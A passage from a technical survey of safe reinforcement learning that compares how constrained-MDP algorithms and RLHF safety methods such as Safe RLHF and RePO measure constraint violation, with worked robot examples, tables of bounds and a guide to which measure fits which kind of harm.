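For the robot that moves fast or slowly, ρ is 4. With a margin of 1, it would play the even mix with probability 3/4 and the cautious policy with probability 1/4. Its expected cost would fall from 10 to 9 and its reward from 6 to 5.5. If the margin stayed at 1, the robot would lose this 0.5 of reward in every episode and regret would grow in proportion to K, so the margin has to shrink during the run. How fast it can shrink depends on how one measures violation.

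### Margins that cover the total error

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, add a margin to a dual method and call the result OptPess-PrimalDual. In each episode it computes the best policy for the current price on cost, using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. The margin enters only through the multiplier:

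λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + C̃_k(π_k) − b + ε_k]₊

The telescoping argument now gives

signed violation ≤ (total estimation error) + λ_{K+1} − Σ ε_k

The sum of the margins offsets the other two terms. Leaving out smaller terms, Liu, Zhou and colleagues bound the estimation error by 8H²·Z and the final multiplier by 8H²·√K, where Z is √(S³A·K·ln(K/δ′)) and δ′ is the allowed failure probability divided by a factor for the size of the problem. Their margins shrink roughly like 1/√k and add up to about 10H²·Z. With at least two states and two actions, 2H²·Z is larger than 8H²·√K, so the margins eventually exceed the two bounds combined, and the signed violation stays below a constant however long the run lasts. Regret is still of order √K, because the margins sum to order √K and each unit of margin adds at most H/ρ to it.

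The constant can be large. Early in the run, the margin may exceed the Slater gap, so no policy meets the tightened limit. The margin takes on the order of H⁴S³A/ρ² episodes to fall to half the gap. For 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 4, this is about 5 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The designer must also know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, though not the policy itself.

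### Why strong violation needs more

The bound is on [Σ v_k]₊, so safe episodes still offset unsafe ones. Suppose the fast-or-slow robot uses such a method and knows all rewards and costs. Then v_k is always +4 or −4, as under the earlier dual rule, and the margin changes only how often the robot chooses each policy. The table shows approximate results over 1,000 episodes, ignoring the net change in the multiplier.

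| Margin | Reckless episodes | Signed violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1/√k | 492 | −64 | 1,968 |
| Constant, 1 | 375 | −1,000 | 1,500 |
| Constant, 4 | 0 | −4,000 | 0 |

A margin of 1/√k is enough to offset a total error of about 60, but it prevents only 8 of the 500 reckless episodes. Preventing all of them requires a margin equal to the Slater gap, which makes the robot always cautious.

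For strong violation, the margin must cover the error within each episode. If the cost of π_k exceeds its target, b − ε_k, by at most e_k, then

[v_k]₊ ≤ [e_k − ε_k]₊

Margin left unused in one episode does not carry over to the next. Under the dual rule, the error e_k never falls below 4, so no shrinking margin can cover it. A shrinking margin therefore works only if the algorithm's errors also shrink, which is why later work combines margins with regularisation.

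### What "zero violation" refers to

Liu, Zhou and colleagues have a second algorithm, OptPess-LP, whose policies all satisfy v_k ≤ 0 with high probability. Their comparison table lists violations of 0 for OptPess-LP and O(1) for OptPess-PrimalDual in the same column, although the 0 holds in every episode and the O(1) bounds only the signed total.

OptPess-LP starts with a known strictly safe policy and its expected cost. It adds confidence bonuses to the estimated costs instead of subtracting them, so a policy looks safe only when the data support it. Even the known policy may look unsafe at first, but the learner plays it until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit (8 for the cautious robot). From then on, the learner solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that look safe.

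The learner could settle for a worse policy because the best safe policy may not look safe yet. To prevent this, the algorithm multiplies the reward bonuses by 1 + 4H/ρ, assuming the known policy is the safest one, which makes little-tried policies attractive enough to explore. With H = 20 steps and a gap of ρ = 4, the factor is 21. With the sizes used above, the initial phase lasts about 20 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These episodes are safe, but each can increase the regret by as much as H.

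OptPess-LP has no strong violation, and only an unsafe policy can earn more reward than π*, so its signed regret equals its strong regret, which is of order √K. Zuo and colleagues write that the safety guarantees of this earlier work "vanish under the more demanding strong metrics", which is true of OptPess-PrimalDual but not of OptPess-LP.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, "zero violation" applies only to the policy the algorithm returns after learning. Liu, Li and Yang achieve it by tightening the limit by a fixed margin, from b to b − Δ. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes to return a policy that is safe and within ε of the best reward. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, it needs only on the order of SAH³/ε². The stricter requirement multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ρ², or 25 for the robot.

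### FlexDOME

FlexDOME, by Zuo and colleagues, is a regularised primal-dual method with a shrinking margin. Its policy update is the exponential-weights rule with an entropy bonus, and its multiplier follows

λ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k·τ_k)·λ_k + η_k·(ṽ_k + ε_k), kept between 0 and 4H/ρ

where ṽ_k is the estimated violation. The designer does not need a safe policy but does need a lower bound on the Slater gap, which sets the cap and the size of the margin. The limit b can even be unknown. If the learner observes a noisy value of it at each step, it uses the average so far.

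At rest, the violation is no longer τλ but τλ − ε_k, so a large enough margin makes the resting policy safe. The schedules are

η_k = k^(−5/6), τ_k = k^(−1/6), ε_k = 3.6·√(H³·C_B)·k^(−1/6)·(ln(4SAHk/δ))^(1/4)

C_B is a constant that depends on the numbers of states, actions, steps and constraints and on the Slater gap.

Once the margin is at most ρ/2, two inequalities hold in every episode. They use the potential Φ_k, the distance from the resting point that earlier proofs for regularised methods also track:

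[R(π*) − R(π_k)]₊ ≤ H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k) + τ_k·H·ln A + H·ε_k/ρ

[v_k]₊ ≤ [H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k) + 4H·τ_k/ρ − ε_k]₊

The margin adds to the first bound and reduces the second. The second bound also avoids Müller and colleagues' bias term, H²/(ρ·λ_max), which shrinks only if the multiplier cap λ_max grows. FlexDOME can keep the cap fixed because the tightened problem still has a Slater gap of at least ρ/2, so its best multiplier is at most 2H/ρ, well below the cap.

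Expanding √Φ_k gives three errors, and the regularisation bias is the fourth. Zuo and colleagues split the margin into four parts, one for each.

| Error | How fast it shrinks | Part of the margin that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the resting point at the start | k^(−1/2) | A small multiple of k^(−1/6) |
| Finite step size | k^(−1/3) | A small multiple of k^(−1/6) |
| Estimation | k^(−1/6), with a logarithmic factor | The same rate with a larger constant |
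| Regularisation bias | (4H/ρ)·k^(−1/6) | Exactly (4H/ρ)·k^(−1/6) |

The first two errors shrink faster than their parts of the margin, so the margin eventually exceeds them. The estimation error is the hardest to cover. The errors up to episode k sum to at most order √k, and the latest ones enter Φ_k with weight η_k = k^(−5/6). Their contribution to Φ_k is therefore at most of order k^(−1/3), and its square root is at most of order k^(−1/6).

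From some fixed episode on, the margin exceeds the combined error, so every policy is safe. Only earlier episodes add to the strong violation, which is therefore Õ(1), constant up to logarithms. The margin can increase the strong regret by as much as H·ε_k/ρ in each episode. These terms are of order k^(−1/6), so their sum over K episodes is of order K^(5/6).

### Are the exponents optimal?

Zuo and colleagues describe these decay rates as necessary conditions and as the best balance within their framework. Kitamura and colleagues' schedules have the same trade-off. If τ_k = k^(−a) and η_k = k^(−c), the bias is of order k^(−a) and the estimation error is of order k^(1/4 − c/2), while a + c must not exceed 1. When a + c = 1, the two errors shrink equally fast at a = 1/6 and c = 5/6.

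This is the best choice for these upper bounds, but it does not establish a lower bound on the regret of FlexDOME or any other algorithm. A sharper estimate of the errors would permit a smaller margin and lower regret. OptPess-LP already achieves √K regret with zero violation when the designer knows a safe policy.

### How large the constant is

Before the margin falls to ρ/2, the proof has no useful bound and counts a violation of up to H for every episode. The length of this phase is of order (H³·C_B)³, with an additional logarithmic factor. If C_B were 1, five steps per episode would give about two million episodes. But C_B is far larger, because for one constraint it is

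C_B = (1 + 8H/ρ)·4H·√(2SA)·(H·√S + H + 1) + (4H/ρ)·√(2H)

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. In their setup the Slater gap cannot exceed 2.5, and at 2.5, C_B is about 136,000. The initial phase then lasts about 5 × 10^21 episodes, even before constants and logarithms. CPD-PO's bound grows like √K, but for a problem of this size it stays below FlexDOME's constant bound until about 10^36 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

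The proof also has a gap. Φ_k measures the distance to the resting point of episode k, which moves as τ_k and ε_k shrink, but the recursion for Φ_k treats the resting points of consecutive episodes as identical and includes no bound on how far they move. Accounting for the movement may change only the constants, but those matter because the margin and the estimation error shrink at the same rate, so the margin covers the error only if its constant is larger.

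### The experiments

Each run lasted 80,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Zuo and colleagues set each reward randomly to 0 or 1 and the utility to one minus the reward, so that reward and safety conflict. They multiplied the margin by 10^(−5) and the confidence bonuses by 10^(−3), because the theoretical values are too conservative for runs of this length.

The rescaling is unavoidable because, with a Slater gap of 2.5, the theorem's margin in the last episode would be about 4,900, while no policy can have a cost above 5. The scaled margin starts at about 0.26 and ends near 0.05. The tested algorithm has the structure of FlexDOME, but the theorem does not cover it because the margin is rescaled.

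FlexDOME had almost no violation in individual episodes, and its strong violation stayed nearly flat, while that of a standard primal-dual method and of Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm kept growing. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back, which agrees with the argument that a margin alone cannot cover them. Larger margins reduced violation further but raised regret. The experiments included none of the methods with √K bounds.

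The flat curve is hard to reconcile with the published schedules. In this test problem the cost of each action equals its reward, so the best multiplier is 1. In the last episode τ_k is about 0.15, and the resting violation, τλ − ε_k, should be about 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A violation of that size in every episode would not produce a flat curve. The runs may have used weaker regularisation than the theorem prescribes.

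### The final policy

FlexDOME's last-iterate theorem guarantees that the final policy has exactly zero violation and a reward shortfall of order ε. The method uses a constant step size of order ε³, with regularisation and a margin of order ε, and needs about 1/ε⁴ updates, up to a logarithmic factor. The regularisation bias, the error from finite steps and the remaining influence of the starting point are then all of order ε, so a margin slightly larger than their sum removes the violation.

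The proof assumes a known environment, so there are no estimation errors to account for. For an unknown environment, the earlier k^(−1/6) bound on the reward shortfall gives more information about late policies, which are also safe with high probability. But this guarantee holds only after the long initial phase.

### Hard constraints and a known safe policy

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues study problems where rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes but costs come from a fixed distribution. They note that the literature uses "hard constraints" for three different goals, and they address all three: sublinear strong violation, safety in every episode, and constant strong violation.

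For safety in every episode, their algorithm S-OPS needs a strictly safe policy whose expected cost is at least some known margin d below the limit. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe how it works. S-OPS picks a promising candidate policy and computes a pessimistic estimate w_k of its cost. If w_k is above b, it plays the known policy instead of the candidate with probability

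μ_k = (w_k − b) / (w_k − b + d)

For a robot that knows the cautious policy, d is 4. If the candidate is the reckless policy and the estimate is exact, w_k is 14 and μ_k is 1/2. The expected cost is then half of 6 plus half of 14, which is 10. Before the robot has any data, w_k is 20 and μ_k is about 0.71, so it already tries the candidate in 29% of episodes.

"Zero violation" therefore means zero on average over a coin flip. The robot follows the selected policy for the whole episode, even if it is the unsafe one. For violation measured after the flip, Zuo and Stradi's analysis still bounds the expected strong violation at order √K, because each run of an uncertain candidate adds data and lowers the next estimates.

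The same fact limits how often the learner plays the known policy. Rearranging the formula gives μ_k·d = (1 − μ_k)·(w_k − b). The right-hand side is the candidate's estimated excess weighted by how often the candidate runs, and its sum over k is of order √K. The learner therefore plays the known policy about √K/d times. Zuo and Stradi use this to lower the regret bound of S-OPS from order √K/d² to √K/d for margins below 1.

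A small d still leads to high regret. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin while staying safe, then uses it as the fallback. Its regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(d·ρ), and they prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better, up to logarithmic factors. If d is 0.1 and ρ is 4, the regret over a million episodes is about 250 instead of 10,000, ignoring all other factors.

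The third algorithm of Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, CV-OPS, doesn't need to be given a safe policy, because it finds one during an initial search that may violate the limit. Zuo and Stradi list its strong violation as order 1/ρ⁴, which doesn't grow with K, and its regret as order √K. The regret bound is on signed regret, but when rewards come from a fixed distribution, the inequality between strong and signed regret implies a √K bound on strong regret too. CV-OPS therefore has about the same strong violation as FlexDOME in terms of K, and lower regret. Zuo and colleagues mention this result in their review of earlier work but leave it out of their comparison table. FlexDOME adds a guarantee for the latest policy and a simple update that needs no optimisation over visit frequencies.

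### The methods compared

The table covers methods for unknown environments that bound violation during learning. Its results are for fixed reward and cost distributions and show only the dependence on K, omitting logarithmic factors. "Signed only" means that the theorem allows cancellation. For S-OPS and MA-OPS, violation is zero before the coin flip.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Last-iterate guarantee | Needs a known safe policy | Main computation per episode |
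|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard primal-dual | Signed only | Signed only | No | No, but a bound on ρ | One policy update |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Signed only | Signed only | No | No, but a safe cost value | Solving one MDP |
| OptCMDP | √K | √K | No | No | Linear program, S²AH variables |
| OptAug-CMDP | √K | √K | No | Yes | Solving many MDPs |
| CPD-PO | √K | √K | No | No, but a bound on ρ | One policy update |
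| OMDPD | √K | √K | No | No | Two convex problems |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | For a planned K | No, but a bound on ρ | One policy update |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | Yes | No | One policy update |
| FlexDOME | K^(5/6) | Constant | Yes | No, but a bound on ρ | One policy update |
| CV-OPS | √K | Constant | No | No | Convex problem |
| OptPess-LP | √K | 0 | No | Yes | Linear program, SAH variables |
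| S-OPS and MA-OPS | √K | 0 | No | Yes | Convex problem |

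## Averages that remain inside a single episode

Strong violation stops one episode from offsetting another, but each episode's violation, v_k, is itself based on an average. It compares the policy's expected cost with the limit, and within that expectation low-cost runs still offset high-cost ones.

Suppose a robot takes a shortcut in episodes of H = 100 steps, with a cost limit of b = 10. In nine episodes out of ten it meets nobody and the cost is 0. In one out of ten it gets stuck in a crowd and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, for a total of 100. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the limit, so v_k is 0 in every episode. Strong, squared and peak violation are therefore also 0. Yet over 1,000 episodes, about 100 exceed the limit by 90 each.

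### Where to take the positive part

Let c_h be the cost that the robot actually incurs at step h, and Z the total over the run, so that C(π) = E[Z]. Then

E([Z − b]₊) ≥ [E[Z] − b]₊ = [v(π)]₊

The inequality holds because [Z − b]₊ is never less than Z − b or 0, so its expectation is at least [E[Z] − b]₊. The difference between the two sides is the amount that cancels. If the expected cost equals the limit, the excess from runs above the limit must equal the unused allowance from runs below it, with both averaged over all runs. For the shortcut, both averages are 9 (0.1 × 90 and 0.9 × 10).

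Costs can also cancel between the steps of one run. If each step gets an equal share b/H of the limit, the same argument gives

Σ E([c_h − b/H]₊) ≥ E([Z − b]₊) ≥ [v(π)]₊

where the sum runs over the steps. The table applies the three measures to the shortcut and to two policies of the fast-or-slow robot, which has a limit of 10 close passes in 20 steps.

| Positive part taken for | Shortcut | Even mix | Cautious |
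|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's expected cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each run | 9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Each step | 9 | 5 | 3 |

### A measure that even the best policy fails

If we keep the old constraint and add up the excess of the actual runs, even the best safe policy accumulates excess. As we saw earlier, this policy, the even mix, exceeds the limit in about 41% of its runs. A learner that played it from the first episode would have no regret and no strong violation, but its realised excess would grow by 0.88 per episode, to about 880 after 1,000 episodes.

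The cautious policy earns 2 fewer parcels per run than the even mix and is the safest one this robot has, but it still accumulates a realised excess of about 24 over 1,000 runs. Every learner's expected total therefore grows in proportion to K.

The constraint has to change along with the measure. The designer needs a requirement on runs that some policy can meet, such as "at most 5% of runs may exceed 10", and should measure regret against the best policy that meets it. The cautious policy meets this requirement, since it exceeds 10 in only 1.7% of runs. The violation of an episode is then the policy's probability of exceeding 10, minus 0.05. This can be negative, so in a signed sum over episodes, negative values would again cancel positive ones.

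### Limits on single steps

Some limits apply at every moment. A battery-powered robot can't draw more energy in one step than the battery can supply, whatever it saves in other steps. Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami (2020), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints*, study such limits for a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities. With a cost limit of ℓ per step, their constraint is

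E([c_h − ℓ]₊) ≤ 0 for every step h

If a quantity is never negative, its expectation is zero only if the quantity is zero with probability one. When this formula takes the expectation over runs, other runs therefore cannot cancel out one that exceeds the constraint limit.

Step-wise limits also remove the reason for randomising. An action in a given state either meets the limit or breaks it, and choosing randomly between the two kinds of action would still break it some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) had already turned the problem into one without constraints, and Bai and colleagues credit Gattami with showing that some deterministic policy is always optimal. The learner still has to plan ahead, since an allowed action may lead to a state where every action breaks the limit.

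Like any clipped constraint, this one has no Slater gap. Bai and colleagues get around this by allowing a small excess ξ. They then subtract a steep penalty from the reward of each step, which for one constraint is

η·[c_h − ℓ − ξ]₊

The remaining problem is an ordinary MDP, which they solve with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without building a model of the environment. The penalty weight η is 2H/γ, where γ is at most ξ. For a target error of ε, they set ξ to ε/(2H). With H = 20 steps and ε = 0.1, ξ is 0.0025 and η is at least 16,000.

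Their theorem again covers one constraint. It gives a policy whose reward shortfall and total step-wise excess are each at most ε after on the order of H⁶SA/ε² episodes. This count appears to treat γ as a constant. But γ shrinks with ε, and their bound on the shortfall in penalised reward is proportional to η, so by this argument the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴.

The policy in the theorem is a mixture of all the policies played, but as with strong bounds, good policies cannot offset bad ones in the average. If the mixture's total is at most 0.1, a policy drawn from it has at most a 10% chance of an expected excess of 1 or more. Later work has applied such limits in deep reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier.

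### Limits on whole runs

A limit on whole runs lets steps within a run offset each other, but doesn't let one run offset another. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider two such limits in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. A chance constraint caps the probability that a run's cost exceeds a threshold. The other limit caps the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%.

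A chance constraint and a CVaR limit can rank policies in opposite ways, because a chance constraint ignores how far a run exceeds the threshold. Suppose a chance constraint allows 10% of runs to cost more than 10. The shortcut just passes, with exactly 10% of its runs above that threshold, and the even mix fails with 41%. But the worst 10% of runs cost 100 on average for the shortcut and only 13.9 for the even mix, so a CVaR limit of 15 rejects the shortcut and accepts the even mix.

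CVaR is itself built from a positive part. For the worst fraction q of runs, it equals

the minimum over t of t + E([Z − t]₊)/q

For the even mix and q = 0.1, the minimum is at t = 13, where the expected excess is 0.086 and the formula gives 13 + 0.86 = 13.86. Chow and colleagues derive the gradient of the Lagrangian for such problems and use it in policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms, which improve a policy in small steps. These algorithms still put a multiplier on the constraint, so a run-wise limit doesn't by itself prevent the learner from alternating between policies with too much risk and policies with too little.

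Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set a stricter requirement, that the limit hold with probability one. They add the remaining safety allowance to the state, so that the policy can react to it, and reshape the objective so that the learner avoids exhausting it. The resulting MDP has no separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

Knowing the remaining allowance helps the fast-or-slow robot if it can also wait, with no reward and no cost. It can then move fast until it has made 10 close passes and wait for the rest of the run. No run exceeds 10 close passes, and the robot earns about 5.7 parcels per run, compared with 6 for the even mix. A robot that didn't keep count could guarantee the limit only by moving in at most 10 of the 20 steps, which would earn it 4 parcels. Without waiting or some other action with no cost, even a robot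 that kept count could not keep every run within the limit.

### Averages over prompts

With language models, costs can also cancel between users. A language model is a policy that takes a user's text, the prompt, and writes a response piece by piece. A prompt and its response make up one run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

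For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and rank responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model's score C(x, y) for response y to prompt x is meant to be positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

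Dai and colleagues first write down the goal that C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replace it with an average over prompts and responses:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Safe RLHF requires the average cost of a model's responses, plus a constant d that acts as a safety margin, to be at most zero. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint. The paper reports three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. According to human labels, harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The added prompts may account for part of this drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone.

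An average cost leaves more room for cancellation here than for a robot. The cost of a robot's run cannot fall below 0, so one run can leave at most b of the allowance unused to offset violations in others. The cost model's score has no such floor, so one emphatic refusal can offset several harmful answers. Rare prompts also have little effect on the average. If 1% of prompts lead to responses with a score of +50, an average score of about −0.51 on the other 99% offsets them.

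### Penalising each response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the answer that scored +5 is unsafe.

There are two ways to prevent this, and one is stricter than the other. Write E_x for an average over prompts and E_y for an average over the responses to one prompt. Then

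[E[C]]₊ ≤ E_x([E_y[C]]₊) ≤ E([C]₊)

The middle expression stops prompts from offsetting each other, but a model still scores 0 if half its responses to a prompt are valued at −10 and the other half at +5. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) uses the expression on the right, which penalises every unsafe response, even when the average for its prompt is safe.

In every update, RePO generates a batch of responses and splits it by the sign of the cost. Safe responses affect the model only through their helpfulness. For unsafe responses, the objective also subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight grows by an amount proportional to the batch average of [C]₊ and never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it. They call λ a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier because the strict constraint is unlikely to satisfy Slater's condition.

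The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains first on helpfulness preferences and then on safety preferences. The cost model scored responses to the test prompts of the Safe RLHF dataset. GPT-4o judged a sample of these responses, along with responses to four other sets of prompts on topics such as hate speech and physical danger.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
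|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Cancellation occurs in Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost is almost 7 below the limit of 0 even though about 23% of its responses exceed the limit. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost was already below the limit but nearly half its responses were unsafe. The averaged constraint brought no further improvement, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. Across the training sets in these tests, about a third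 of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with a few with RePO.

RePO and the Safe RLHF baselines differed in more than the positive part, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. The Alpaca-7B baseline is the publicly released model from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds. Peng and colleagues trained the Llama3.2-3B baseline themselves, with a learning rate less than half of RePO's. The cost model used to judge the responses was also used in training, although GPT-4o, which was not, also rated RePO safest.

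RePO also lowered the average cost, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure towards safety overall. A fairer baseline would be Safe RLHF with a larger margin d.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several later methods still constrain an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability, but the limit applies to expected harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalises max(E[C], 0), with costs measured relative to the limit. This takes the positive part after averaging, so safe prompts can still offset unsafe ones. The paper rejects enforcement on every sample as "brittle". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) also constrains expected cost, but it steers a model's output without retraining it.

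Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the distribution of costs instead. They sort the costs of the trained model and of a reference model from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, and require the total improvement to reach a set amount. This total counts only improvements (the positive part of each difference), so a model could meet the requirement by making already harmless responses even safer while its worst responses got worse. Their guarantee of lower risk assumes that no rank gets worse. The method can also give more weight to the higher-cost ranks, and one weighting they test corresponds to CVaR.

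They tested seven weightings on a model with 3 billion parameters. The CVaR weighting gave 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but two of the others did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model above Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and below it in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. All these distributions pool the responses to every prompt, so they don't show whether the least safe responses come from the same few prompts.

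Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each prompt. For every harmful prompt in the training data, the probability of refusal must be at least a set minimum, and for every harmless prompt it must stay below a maximum. Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model breaks that example's limit. The method uses supervised training on fixed examples, so unlike in RLHF, the model doesn't generate responses during training.

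A single multiplier gives harm the same weight on every prompt. Training then reduces harm where this sacrifices little helpfulness and leaves it where the loss in helpfulness would exceed the weighted reduction in harm. Hounie and colleagues found this pattern in a task where a model ranks text passages. With an averaged constraint, the model met the limit by a wide margin on easy examples and missed it badly on hard ones. Tightening the average limit did not shrink the largest violations. This suggests that a tighter limit would not have been enough for Safe RLHF either, though the tasks are very different.

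In the safety task, the worst 5% of test examples had an average constraint value of 0.31 with an averaged constraint and 0.09 with individual ones. The model with individual constraints also stayed closer to the helpful model it started from. It refused all the harmful test prompts, and its score on a standard helpfulness test fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate. On another set of prompts, a learned classifier rated 96% of its answers harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two versions of the averaged constraint and at most 47% for *SafeDPO*, which trains directly on preference data.

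The refusal rate counts answers that contain typical refusal phrases, so it doesn't show whether the rest of an answer was harmless. A limit on a single example can also be impossible to meet if the example is mislabelled or unusually hard. Hounie and colleagues let the method loosen individual limits in exchange for a penalty, and at the two penalty settings they report for this test, the share of harmless answers fell to 77% and 60%. The multipliers exist only for training examples, so Hounie and colleagues rely on test results for new prompts and leave for later work a bound on how well the limits carry over to them.

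## Which measure fits which safety requirement

Safe prompts, runs and episodes can offset unsafe ones in a total. Whether this is a mistake depends on how harm relates to cost.

### Harms and measures

Signed violation suits money, because underspending on one day offsets overspending on another. An advertiser with a budget of 70 euros a week, or 10 a day, might spend 8 euros on each weekday and 15 on each weekend day. The signed violation for the week is 0, while the strong violation is 10 euros, although the advertiser has lost nothing. The same reasoning applies to energy if the supply can absorb the swings. For a battery of limited capacity, Aggarwal's budget violation also matters.

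Signed totals suit even some irreversible harms. Suppose every close pass by the fast-or-slow robot carries the same small risk of injury. Over 1,000 runs, the alternating robot and the even mix both make 10,000 close passes on average, so they cause the same expected number of injuries. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) justify recording all costs, not only the excess above a limit, by similarly arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk.

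Permanence alone is therefore no reason to choose strong violation. Strong violation fits when costs up to the limit do no harm, because an episode far below the limit then prevents no more damage than one exactly at it. Thermal stress in power grids, an example from Zuo and colleagues, can work like this. For instance, a power line might carry loads up to its rating without wear and lose 0.01% of its service life for each unit of excess per day. If the load alternates daily between 4 units above the rating and 4 below, the line loses 20% of its life in 1,000 days. A line that always runs at its rating loses nothing. Both lines have a signed violation of 0, but their strong violations are 2,000 and 0, in proportion to the wear.

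Zuo and colleagues also cite automated anaesthesia in support of strong violation, but there they are concerned with a few severe breaches, which a count records more directly. If patients tolerate small excesses but an excess of 3 or more may cause lasting harm, a strong violation of 300 could come from harmless excesses of 0.1 in each of 3,000 operations or dangerous excesses of 3 in each of 100 operations. The number of episodes unsafe by 3 or more is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. The count should cover operations rather than policies because patients experience actual costs, not expected ones.

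If a harm must never happen, such as a robot knocking somebody down a staircase, the requirement is zero violation in every episode, with the limit set to b = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so signed and strong violation are equal at this limit, and no run can offset another, as with limits on single steps. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for all the methods it compares. The drawback is again the lack of a Slater gap.

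If a developer trains a policy in a simulator, crashes during training hurt nobody. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy, which is the only one people will encounter.

| Requirement | Example | Measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a budget that later savings can repay | Advertising, energy | Signed violation | Overspending on single days |
| Limit a harm that is equal for every unit of cost | Close passes with equal risk | Total cost, which is signed violation plus K·b | How the harm is spread over episodes |
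| Limit damage that adds up above a limit | Thermal stress in a power grid | Strong violation | Whether the excesses were few and large or many and small |
| Avoid harm above a threshold | Anaesthesia | Number of episodes unsafe by ε or more | Smaller excesses, and how far the others went |
| Prevent irreversible harm | A fall down a staircase | Zero violation in every episode | How much reward the learner gives up |
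| Release a safe policy after training in a simulator | A robot trained before delivery | Last-iterate guarantee | Everything before the release |

One system may need several of these measures. A robot that learns in a real building and then works there for years needs a limit on harm during learning as well as a safe final policy.

### Why safety in every episode needs prior knowledge

The release note for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing any. Müller and colleagues explain that a learner cannot do this unaided, because in an unknown constrained MDP it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. They regard this as a limitation of the problem and not of their algorithm.

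In a small example, a robot leaves a room through one of two doors in each episode. A door has cost 0 if it leads to a clear corridor and cost 1 if it leads to a staircase. The cost limit is b = 1/4.

1. The robot has to use a door in every episode.
2. It finds out what is behind a door only by going through it.
3. Nothing it knows at the start rules out a staircase behind either door.

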